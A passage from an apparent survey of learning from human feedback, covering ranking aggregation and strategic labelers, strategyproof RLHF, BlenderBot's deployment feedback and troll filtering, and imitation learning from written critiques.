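The merged order is A, B, C, and the only majority overruled is the narrowest one.

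The reward model then trains on A over B, B over C and A over C. This data omits the fact that three of the nine volunteers preferred B to A, and that most of them preferred C to A. Developers can instead keep all 27 of the volunteers' comparisons and use the Bradley–Terry loss to find the scores that best fit them overall. Or they can take the majority preference on each pair and discard the minority votes as noise, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice. If the reward model is free to give each reply any score, each of the three methods produces a different result from the same nine rankings.

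| Treatment of the nine rankings | Scores that fit best |
|---|---|
| Keep all 27 comparisons | A and B equal, C lower by 0.45 |
| Take the majority verdict on each pair | All three equal |
| Merge by ranked pairs first | A above B, B above C |

In the first row, A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and C wins 7. In the second, every reply wins once and loses once. In the third, the data contain no disagreement, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart unless something limits it, such as the optional penalty Kilcher and colleagues mention.

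OpenAssistant may rarely have needed the full ranked-pairs procedure. The settings listed in the paper allow at most two replies to each message and require three rankings. With only two replies, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, so ranked pairs is the same as a majority vote. The project changed its settings over time, so some messages may have had more replies.

### Ranking strategically

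The merged result puts A first, though A is the least favourite reply of the three volunteers whose true order is B, C, A. Suppose these three report C, B, A instead. A still beats B by 6 to 3 and C still beats A by 5 to 4, but C now also beats B by 5 to 4. C wins both of its contests, so there is no circle and the merged order is C, A, B. The three volunteers still don't get B first, but they prefer C to A, so lying gives them a better result.

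All three have to take part to be sure of this. If only two of them lie, B still beats C by 5 to 4, the same margin by which C beats A, so the outcome depends on how the rule breaks ties. They also need a fairly good idea of how the other six will vote.

The most effective lie depends on the rule for combining the rankings. If the developer kept all 27 comparisons, the same lie would backfire, because C would share first place with A instead of B. One of the four whose true order is A, B, C could still benefit by putting B last, as the dishonest labeler in the first section did with the carrot cake. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers will be combined, and concludes that developers have to account for this when choosing the rule and the incentives.

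Few volunteers would bother to misreport how they rank replies about a cake recipe. A group that wanted a chatbot to favour its politics or products would have more reason to, and could misreport in the same direction on thousands of prompts.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such rules are very limited. Their theorem covers any rule that meets these conditions:

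- It takes a ranking from each voter and picks a single winner, without using chance.
- Voters may rank the candidates in any order.
- At least three candidates can win, each under some combination of rankings.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship: the winner is always one particular voter's favourite among the candidates that can win.

So no improvement to ranked pairs could remove every opportunity to gain by lying while still giving all the volunteers a say. But the theorem does not show that these opportunities are common, that voters can recognise them, or that anyone else loses much when voters take them.

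The conditions also allow exceptions. With two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, since a vote for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate. This holds for a single OpenAssistant message with two replies, but not for the whole dataset, because a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to other prompts. A volunteer might give a false answer about one pair to change the scores elsewhere.

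Another way to get a strategyproof rule is to assume limits on people's preferences. Suppose replies differ only in length, and each person has an ideal length and likes a reply less the further it is from that ideal. A rule that picks the median ideal is then strategyproof. Someone who wants 200 words when the median is 300 gains nothing by asking for 50, because the median stays at 300.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to reward models, which score every reply instead of choosing a single winner. The policy trained on those scores also chooses its replies partly by chance. Randomness gives only limited help, because under a later extension of the theorem, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed candidates.

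### Training methods that resist strategic labelers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this reasoning to training. It assumes that each reply has known features, that a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them, and that labelers choose between replies according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each labeler judges a fixed set of pairs and can answer as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy that is best for the labelers on average.

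One of its examples can be restated with recipes. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about detail. Recipe A scores 0.5 on both features, and recipe B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both labelers are honest, a method that adds up their rewards picks A, which totals 1, over B, which totals 0.75. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to them. Its total drops to 0.5, B's stays at 0.75, and the method picks B. The first labeler's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

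One liar among many can do far more damage by pretending to strongly like a feature that nobody values but that happens to come with the reply the liar wants. In the worst case, the average benefit drops almost to zero.

Preventing all such lies can also sacrifice most of the benefit. The paper proves that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable benefit, which is 2.5% for a team of 40, about the size of OpenAI's. Suppose each of the 40 has a different favourite reply, and they all like one other reply almost as much. The shared second choice is clearly the best answer, but a strategyproof method essentially has to follow individual favourites, each of which pleases only one person.

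The paper's own method leaves labelers little to gain by lying. It estimates each labeler's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under a cautious estimate based on those medians. As with reply length, exaggerating one's wishes doesn't move the median. The method also assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently. This is often untrue of real replies, since a recipe can hardly become both much shorter and much more detailed.

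With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the range of possible policies well. The loss compared with the best policy is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as labelers are added. The second comes from errors in estimating people's weights, and it grows with the number of labelers. Halving the first term takes four times as many labelers, and each of them must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. Even if all the labelers want the same thing, the factor k remains in the bound. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed around 625,000 tasks of all kinds, fewer than 50 each on average, which is far too few to estimate every person's weights.

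Later results are more encouraging, partly because the problem is set up differently. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that preferences are weighted sums of features. But they take each person's preferences as given instead of estimating them from noisy choices, and treat a deployed model as making a long series of choices between two options. A vote can then settle each choice. Only the side a person takes counts, not how strongly they feel, so exaggerating doesn't help them. They prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof as long as extra votes for an option never hurt it.

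One such rule, random dictatorship, picks a labeler at random for each choice and does what that person would want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model that answers partly at random can give every labeler the same average benefit as this rule, or come as close as desired. There is no limit to how far the rule can fall short of the best policy when a few people feel very strongly about something and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way, because it then mostly follows the slight preference. The researchers did not find this pattern in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The loss there was limited, but on the chatbot data, which had 2,387 annotators, the rule still left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

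They also find that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof rule, but only in an idealised limit where labelers never waver in their choices, the mix of choices is the same in use as in training, and the model picks each option about as often as the labelers did. The last condition is demanding because reinforcement learning can turn a two-to-one preference for lists into a near-certainty, as calculated in the previous section.

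Developers could also design payments so that truthful answers earn the most. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists several such proposals. A volunteer project has no wages to adjust, though its points might partly serve the same purpose. These studies analyze what a self-interested labeler could gain, but do not measure how many labelers behave that way. Other research treats some of the comparisons as corrupted, whatever the motive, and has produced training methods that can tolerate a limited share of them.

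### Choosing which pairs to compare

Collecting several rankings for every set of replies takes a lot of volunteers' time, and many of the resulting comparisons are of little use for training the reward model. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested whether choosing the pairs more carefully would help. They simulated 100 items, each with a hidden true value, and raters who usually preferred the more valuable item but sometimes erred or declared a tie. They judged each method of choosing pairs by the correlation between its estimated values and the true ones.

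The standard approach compares random pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The best alternative tested, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round it updates the items' ratings and favours the pairs with the largest p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. This value is 0.25 for an even contest but about 0.05 when one item has a 95% chance of winning, so the method leaves such uneven pairs until later or skips them.

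Comparing each of the 4,950 possible pairs once gave a correlation of about 0.96. Swiss InfoGain did better with roughly a ninth as many comparisons. The researchers then varied the number of comparisons allowed from 500 to 20,000 and repeated each simulation 100 times. In these runs, Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons on average, about 86% fewer than the more than 17,500 that the standard approach needed to overtake it. Above roughly 15,000 comparisons, the most accurate method was to go through all the pairs repeatedly and count each item's wins.

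The saving may be smaller in practice. The published code fits the Bradley–Terry model with only 20 small updates, and a more thorough fit might have narrowed the gap. Swiss InfoGain also needs the results of each round before it can choose the next pairs, while developers can choose random pairs in advance. The simulation puts all 100 items in one pool, whereas people usually compare chatbot replies to the same prompt. Nine replies give only 36 pairs to choose from, and OpenAssistant's two replies give one. A project like that could still use the idea to decide which prompts should get a fourth or fifth ranking.

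The simulation treats all disagreement as noise, so a method that seeks out close contests would need to be used with some care. When people want different things, the method would keep sending the same pairs to more volunteers, and the extra votes would measure the split more precisely without resolving it.

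## The self-feeding chatbot and BlenderBot 3: asking users what went wrong

OpenAssistant's volunteers visited its website to produce training data. Most people who use a chatbot only want to talk to it, but it could learn a lot from their conversations. Researchers at Stanford University and Facebook tried to use such conversations three years before InstructGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes their "self-feeding chatbot", which looked for signs that a user was unhappy and then asked what it should have said. In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, collected feedback from the public with its chatbot BlenderBot 3.

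### The question after a mistake

The self-feeding chatbot made small talk. It could not compose sentences, so it picked each reply from about 128,000 lines that people had written. It first trained on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which pairs of paid workers got to know each other.

The self-feeding chatbot also needed a satisfaction classifier, a model that estimates whether the user is happy with the last reply. To train one, the researchers had workers chat with an early version and rate each reply from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied. They discarded the 2s to separate the two groups more clearly, which probably made the classifier's task easier than it would be in real use.

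Paid workers then stood in for the public, and each turn went like this:

1. The chatbot replied and the user wrote back.
2. The classifier read the user's message in context and estimated satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Above 0.5, the conversation went on, and the user's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate.
4. Below 0.5, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It stored the answer and invited the user to pick a new topic.

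From time to time, the researchers retrained the chatbot on everything it had collected.

Imitating users makes sense in small talk because both speakers have the same role. It would not work for the parent who wanted a cake recipe, since the chatbot would learn to ask for recipes instead of providing them.

The answers in step 4 varied in form. In a sample of 200, 53% could have served as replies unchanged, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Others suggested a reply ("you could say..."), gave an instruction or listed several options. The researchers left the answers unedited and trained the chatbot to predict which one the user would give, marking this as a separate task from replying. The same network did both tasks, so it could learn from "answer the question about having children!" without saying that to a user.

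The project released 513,000 messages from these conversations, 42,000 satisfaction ratings and 62,000 pieces of textual feedback.

### Larger gains when data were scarce

The researchers tested the chatbot by giving it 20 lines and having it pick the one a person had actually said next. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| PersonaChat examples | PersonaChat only | With 60,000 imitated messages | With 60,000 feedback answers | With both |
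|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 39.7% |
| 40,000 | 36.2% | 37.9% | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| 60,000 | 39.1% | 40.2% | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| 131,438 | 44.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% | 46.3% |

The gain from adding both kinds of data shrank from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6 as the amount of PersonaChat data grew. With 20,000 PersonaChat examples, adding 120,000 examples from the chatbot's own conversations helped about as much as adding 40,000 more from PersonaChat. The chatbot's conversations are therefore a good substitute if users talk for free, although these users were paid.

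On average, 20,000 answers to the chatbot's questions helped about as much as 60,000 imitated messages, probably because each answer was about a mistake the chatbot had just made. Answers collected after retraining helped slightly more, by 0.4 points. But the test only measures how well the chatbot predicts what people say, so a chatbot could score higher without becoming better to talk to.

### When the chatbot misses a complaint

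A chatbot could instead ask for help whenever its confidence in a reply is low. Hancock and colleagues expected this to fail because a model that performs badly is also bad at detecting its own mistakes. They compared how well the two approaches identified replies that users disliked.

| Method | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of bad replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the chosen reply | 39% | 99% |
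| Satisfaction classifier, 1,000 training examples | 84% | 84% |
| Satisfaction classifier, 40,000 training examples | 96% | 84% |

The confidence method caught nearly all the bad replies, but only because it raised an alarm almost every time. When the researchers required at least half its alarms to be correct, it caught only 4% of the bad replies. Small talk often allows several good replies, so a chatbot that is unsure which to choose isn't necessarily about to make a mistake. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which sees the user's reaction, while the confidence method has to act before the user reacts. But asking afterwards means the user sees only one bad reply first, which seems acceptable in small talk.

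The classifier also determines when the chatbot asks users what went wrong, and it still missed 16% of the bad replies after training on 40 times as many ratings. When it misses a complaint, the chatbot doesn't ask for feedback and stores the complaint as an example to imitate. In one published conversation, a user asked how old the chatbot's children were and got a reply about air conditioning. The user objected, "that has nothing to do with what i said," and the chatbot started talking about straightening its hair.

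The chatbot asked for feedback after roughly one user message in three. If the classifier was as accurate in these conversations as in the test, then out of 100 messages it caught about 28 complaints, missed 5 and mistook 5 other messages for complaints. The missed complaints would then make up about 8% of the messages the chatbot learned to imitate.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* also reports that when the chatbot imitated the complaints that the classifier catches, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 PersonaChat examples and by 0.6 points with the full set. Imitating satisfied users had added 0.3 points with the full set, so the complaints more than cancelled the benefit. The 5 in 100 that get past the classifier should do much less harm.

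A misjudged reply does more damage if the chatbot imitates itself, because it then learns to repeat the mistake. When Hancock and colleagues added the chatbot's own replies to the full PersonaChat data, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 39.0%. Keeping only the replies that the classifier approved raised it only to 40.4%. They explain that excellent replies are harder to detect than bad ones, because complaints resemble one another, whereas a user who gets an excellent reply carries on talking. They therefore had the chatbot imitate only its users.

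The self-feeding chatbot can't correct its classifier after release, because users no longer give ratings. For example, if the classifier doesn't recognise sarcasm as a complaint, the chatbot will never ask sarcastic users what went wrong.

### What each kind of feedback added

BlenderBot 3 was a much larger system, with 175 billion parameters, and it could search the internet. Meta opened it to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they were asked for a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical", and could then write a comment.

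Around the same time, Meta tested which kinds of feedback were worth collecting. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid workers to complete tasks with smaller chatbots, such as finding recipes for healthy food. After every reply, the worker said whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, the worker described the problem, identified the step that had failed and corrected it by writing a better search query, selecting the relevant search result or writing a better reply. The chatbot continued from the correction, so one mistake did not ruin the rest of the conversation.

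The researchers trained two chatbots on different parts of this feedback, and workers judged the new replies.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad labels | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
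| Corrections to the step, plus labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Feedback on which step had failed improved both chatbots more than a corrected reply alone. This fits the argument in the first section that feedback is more useful when it locates the error. SeeKeR improved more because developers can directly train its separate steps for searching and replying.

Written comments came last among the types of feedback, but this may be largely because of the training method. The researchers used the 2019 approach of training the chatbot to predict the comment, which only indirectly teaches it to reply better. They used the good-or-bad labels with a more sophisticated method, Director, which trains a second output to judge whether each possible next word belongs in a good reply. When they used the labels with a simpler method that generated several replies and chose the best, BlenderBot 2 scored 36.1%,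 slightly below its score with comments.

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) made comments more useful by training a second model to rewrite bad replies based on them. They then trained BlenderBot 2 on the rewrites and on replies that a classifier judged good. Its share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 41.9%, even though they kept labels and human corrections for only a fifth of the data. Training BlenderBot 2 directly on the comments made its replies less like human-written ones.

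### Real users complain less clearly

Shi and colleagues' method relies heavily on a satisfaction classifier. Unlike the self-feeding chatbot, BlenderBot 2 was trained to imitate its own approved replies, so any bad reply the classifier approved became a training example.

On the paid workers' conversations, the classifier scored about 95% with the user's next message and about 75% without it. Each score is the average of its accuracy on good replies and on bad ones, so guessing would score 50%. On 923 replies from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, the same classifier scored 59.7% with the next message and 56.6% without it.

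A classifier that scores 59.7% and never rejects a good reply catches only about a fifth of the bad ones. With the same score, a classifier that catches 60% of the bad replies would also reject about 40% of the good ones.

The paid workers had to explain every bad reply in their next message, which made complaints easy to recognise. Members of the public could change the subject, repeat the question or leave. The classifier had not trained on public conversations, and the correct answers came from outside judges instead of the users, so 59.7% is not an upper limit for such a classifier. The result does show that a high score with cooperative workers is weak evidence of how well a classifier will work after release.

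Dissatisfaction is still hard to detect, even with better language models. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compared predictions with users' own reports and found that users' next messages reveal dissatisfaction only "to some extent". A change from how a person wrote earlier in the conversation may be a clue. Models of all users together also tend to suppress minority preferences, according to *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

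Thumbs do not solve the problem either, because most people don't use them. Meta's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reports that people flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate. Xu, Ju and colleagues later analysed 2.8 million replies in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) and found that users had rated fewer than 5% of them. Users disliked 2.2% of replies, but paid judges considered 16.9% of a sample bad. For inappropriate replies, the figures were 0.1% and 1.1%. A developer who treated silence as approval would have counted most of the bad replies as good.

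### Finding the trolls

Satisfied users can also teach a chatbot bad behavior. Someone who enjoys trading insults with the self-feeding chatbot looks satisfied, so the chatbot would learn to imitate the insults. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls.

In one test, simulated users each labeled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from these labels. Half of the users were honest and half were trolls. The most successful filter first trained models on part of the data and used them to check the labels in the rest. If a user disagreed with the models too often, the filter discarded all of that user's labels. For the remaining users, it removed only the individual labels that looked wrong.

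| Type of troll | Behaviour | Error with no filter | Error with this filter | Error with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Does the same with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Often labels at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Calls everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Calls everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
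| Gaslight | Writes only disguised abuse and calls it safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

With only honest users, the filter raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%. Against standard trolls, checking labels one at a time gave an error of 19%, and discarding whole users gave 23%. Combining the two methods did better because trolls tend to give wrong labels repeatedly but still give some correct ones. However, nearly half of the labels the combination removed in the standard case were correct.

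None of the filters improved on ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most increased the error. The data contained no correctly labeled examples of disguised abuse, so the models used for checking had little chance to learn to recognize it. The user who insults the self-feeding chatbot is a troll of this kind, because the satisfaction classifier marks the insults as good examples. Ju and colleagues consider the gaslight case realistic.

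They also tested the approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It again helped to consider a user's other messages when identifying bad ones. This test involved bad messages rather than false ratings, so it doesn't show how well the filters would catch someone who writes politely but clicks the wrong thumb.

### BlenderBot 3x

In 2023 Meta released BlenderBot 3x, trained on the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3. Xu, Ju and colleagues estimate that about 30% of participants had adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. Filtering out unreliable users raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. The public had supplied about 94,000 ratings, but a reward model trained on about 23,000 paid judgments was more accurate, at 88.8%. Adding the filtered ratings to the paid judgments raised accuracy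 to 89.2%.

Training a smaller version of the chatbot to imitate users no longer worked. The share of its replies that the reward model classified as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Paid judges had rated 66% of the users' messages as good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's, so the chatbot was now imitating messages that were generally worse than its own. Even in ordinary conversations, the users' share of good messages was 10 points lower than the chatbot's.

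Learning from the chatbot's own replies worked much better than it had in 2019. Meta used a reward model to sort the replies into good and bad, then trained the chatbot to produce more good replies and fewer bad ones. With a reward model trained only on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the share of good replies rose to 89.5%. It reached 90.4% with Meta's main reward model, which also used paid judgments and safety data. An imperfect reward model can therefore still be useful when most of the replies are already good.

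Meta repeated this process three times for the full-sized chatbot. The researchers noticed that the reward model missed faults such as repeated phrases, so they added rules to catch them. Without those rules, the chatbot could have kept learning from the faulty replies as good examples. In the final test, paid judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The test used only conversations that seemed safe, and the judges did the same kind of rating that had trained the reward model. Members of the public gave a thumbs up to 3.5% of the new version's replies, up from 2.1% for BlenderBot 3.

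Meta released the public's written comments along with the conversations, but did not use them to train BlenderBot 3x.

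## Written critiques turned into better answers

Shi and colleagues' method of rewriting BlenderBot 2's bad replies resembles one that researchers at New York University had already tried on summaries and later named imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). In ILF, a person comments on a model's output, a model writes several refinements based on the comment, and the policy learns to imitate the best one.

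### One summary in four steps

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues first tested this on Reddit posts. In one post, a woman wrote that her boyfriend had invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. InstructGPT's summary covered the invitation, her worry about implying that she would one day be their daughter, and her question of whether it was too soon.

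1. One of the researchers commented that the summary left out two facts. The couple had not yet talked about a future together, and she couldn't spend the day with her own mother, which was partly why he had invited her.
2. InstructGPT read the post, the summary and the comment, and wrote 20 refinements. One of them advised her to go so that she could get to know his parents, which the comment had not asked for. When InstructGPT had to improve the summary without seeing the comment, it returned the same text.
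3. The researchers converted the comment and each refinement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and selected the refinement closest to the comment. It said that she felt weird about the visit because they hadn't discussed a future together, and that she also couldn't spend the day with her own mother.
4. GPT-3 trained to produce this refinement from the post alone. The loss was −log P(refinement | post), so neither the comment nor the first summary appeared in the training example.

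The selected refinement adds both missing facts but drops her question about whether it is too soon. It also mentions her own mother as a separate problem instead of a reason for the invitation, and it begins with "The original poster", a phrase from the comment.

The researchers wrote 100 comments and trained GPT-3 on the resulting refinements. On 100 new posts, one of them preferred the trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, and preferred InstructGPT's to the users' own 35% of the time. The result is promising for so little data, but the people who designed the method also wrote the comments and judged the summaries.

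### Five thousand comments

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* repeated the experiment with 5,000 posts and 31 annotators from the data-labeling company Surge AI. For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, commented on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The model now wrote five refinements per post. The researchers asked the same model whether each refinement incorporated the comment, wording the question in five ways, and kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".

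Other people then checked the refinements.

| Summary | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the comment's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with the comment, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with the comment, picked by the model | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by an annotator | 83.2% | 74.0% |

An equally good summary would win 50% of the time, so about half of the selected refinements' advantage came simply from asking the model to try again. The comment and the selection step each contributed about a quarter.

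The researchers compared the models' summaries of 698 new posts with summaries written by people. GPT-3 trained on refinements won 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% when trained on the annotators' ideal summaries and 27.3% when trained on the uncorrected first summaries. The model that wrote those first summaries won 22.5% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead of refinements over the annotators' summaries could be due to chance. In a separate evaluation, these two methods scored 36.0% and 35.4%.

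The tie is interesting because people clearly preferred the annotators' summaries to the refinements. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 learned more easily from the refinements because they were closer to how it already wrote. Even before this training, it predicted the refinements more accurately than the annotators' summaries.

Comments didn't save much labor, though. Annotators took an average of 183 seconds to write one, compared with 196 for an ideal summary and only 62 for a comparison. A reward model trained on the 5,000 comparisons also gave better results than the model trained on refinements. When it chose the best of 64 summaries from the original model, its choice beat human-written summaries 45.1% of the time. This method requires generating 64 summaries per request, while the refinement-trained model generates only one. Having the reward model choose from 64 summaries by the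 refinement-trained model raised the figure to 50.8%, so the comments seem to have provided information that the comparisons had not.

Training on 100 comments written by the researchers gave a strong result, but training on 100 comments from annotators did not. The model trained on the annotators' comments won 19.6% of the time, less than the model that wrote the first summaries. The annotators' comments were more varied, whereas the researchers had written theirs to explain how to improve a summary.

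### Seventy-eight repaired programs

Developers can test a program by running it, which they can't do with a summary. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used ILF on a code model with 6.1 billion parameters and 974 beginner-level Python problems. The model attempted each problem 30 times and never solved about a third of them. For each of these, annotators picked a failed program, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. In one example, an annotator pointed out that a program meant to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list also counted zero and negative numbers.

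The researchers kept 195 examples after checking them. Each took annotators 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. The researchers used 44 of them to train a copy of the model to repair programs. Given comments on 128 other problems, this copy produced at least one working program for 78 of them. The researchers trained the final model on those 78 programs and tested it on 100 further problems.

| Training data | Solved on one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
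|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Programs repaired by annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements based on annotators' comments | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's comments and refinements | 25% | 59% |

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the work, reports a rise from 22% to 36% as its main result. The 22% is the score of the model fine-tuned on the dataset's solutions, which lowered its single-attempt accuracy. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the gain is 10 points. The 3-point lead over training on programs repaired by annotators is small for a test of 100 problems.

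InstructGPT's comments were much less useful than people's. In a sample of 50, people's comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% of the failed programs and wrote something unrelated about another 8%. But its refinements were often correct even when its comments weren't, so a working refinement doesn't prove that the comment was right. People's comments were longer, and the repair model succeeded less often when a comment described several bugs. All these models are now obsolete, and current ones are far better at writing and criticizing code.

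### What survives in the refinement

In ILF, a comment affects training only through the changes it makes to the text. The policy is trained on a summary that mentions the woman's own mother, but nothing indicates that this fact had been missing or that it matters more than the words around it. The loss covers every token, so the policy also learns to leave out her question and to write "The original poster". It gets no direct signal that the first summary was worse. If the refining model can't use a comment, that comment doesn't affect the final model. In the code experiment, the final model learned nothing from the comments on the 50 problems without a working repair.

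The mathematical justification for ILF also shows how much depends on selection. Ideally, the policy would write each summary x with a probability proportional to exp(β × R(x)), where R(x) is the summary's quality and a larger β favors the best summaries more strongly. Nobody can sample from this ideal distribution, so ILF samples refinements and should weight each one in proportion to

exp(β × R(x)) / q(x),

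where q(x) is the probability that the whole process of commenting and refining produces x. Nobody can calculate q(x) either. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* assumes that it is roughly constant because the comments are good. It also makes β extremely large, so the refinement with the highest R gets all the weight. In practice, R is whatever the selector measures, and any systematic error in the selector goes straight into the training data.

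*Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a post by the researchers behind ILF, suggests that the method might be safer than RLHF, partly because people can comment on how a model works as well as on its final answer. Neither the summary nor the code experiment tested this. The summary experiment found that training on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than training on human-written summaries, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.10 compared with 0.55. In models trained on comparisons, larger shifts tend to bring more undesirable behavior, but it is unclear whether this also applies to ILF.

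### Asking for a reply that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues avoid this loss of information by conditioning the model on the comment, as the first section described. At the optimum, the model follows Bayes' rule:

P(reply | request, comment) ∝ P(reply | request) × P(comment | request, reply).

Suppose the chatbot writes the walnut cake recipe 90% of the time and the sponge recipe 10% of the time. People comment "short, clear, free of nuts" on half of the sponge recipes and 1% of the walnut ones. If someone puts this comment before the request, the sponge has a weight of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 and the walnut cake 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the model should choose the sponge about 85% of the time. During training, the model only has to imitate replies alongside their comments, so nobody has to calculate these probabilities.

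In a second stage, the model trains on its own answers. The researchers put a favorable comment before a problem, the model answers, and a critic writes a new comment on that answer. The model then trains on the answer with the new comment, so if that comment is critical, the model learns to associate the answer with the criticism.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano supplied both the critic's comments and GRPO's scores.

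| Training | Mathematics, average accuracy | General reasoning, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitate correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Condition on comments, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitate correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Condition on comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Conditioning on comments matched the best score-based method in each column, though it still used some scores. The researchers used right-or-wrong checks to choose the first-stage examples and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

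The comments strongly affected the model's answers. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of one set of mathematics problems when the prompt included praise and 17.1% when it included harsh criticism. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its answers contained code. An ordinary chat model's accuracy barely changed with the comment.

GPT-5-nano also imitated the vague, colloquial feedback of ordinary users. Under the same settings, training on these comments gave 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. This suggests that comments needn't be polished to be useful, but real users also misunderstand answers, change their minds and complain about things unrelated to quality.

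Training a model to write comments is much less effective. When Luo and colleagues trained the same model to critique answers, its accuracy in mathematics fell to 9.1%. In the summary study, GPT-3 had a win rate of 26.1% when it was trained to write a comment followed by a refinement, compared with 36.0% when it was trained to write only the refinement. This may explain why comments helped least in Meta's experiments, where the chatbots were trained to predict them.

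Other ways of training on textual feedback have also compared well with training on scores. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its method matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on summarization with 20% of the samples and did better at reducing toxic text.

### Requesting a critique during reinforcement learning

Written feedback can also help a model find good replies to learn from in reinforcement learning. In a method Song and colleagues developed in 2026, the model answers, receives written feedback and answers again, then trains to give the second answer without seeing the feedback. Their work focuses on tasks with checkable answers.

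*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to train DITTO, a model that imitates people, such as chatbot users or students who make mistakes. Such behavior is harder to check than a program.

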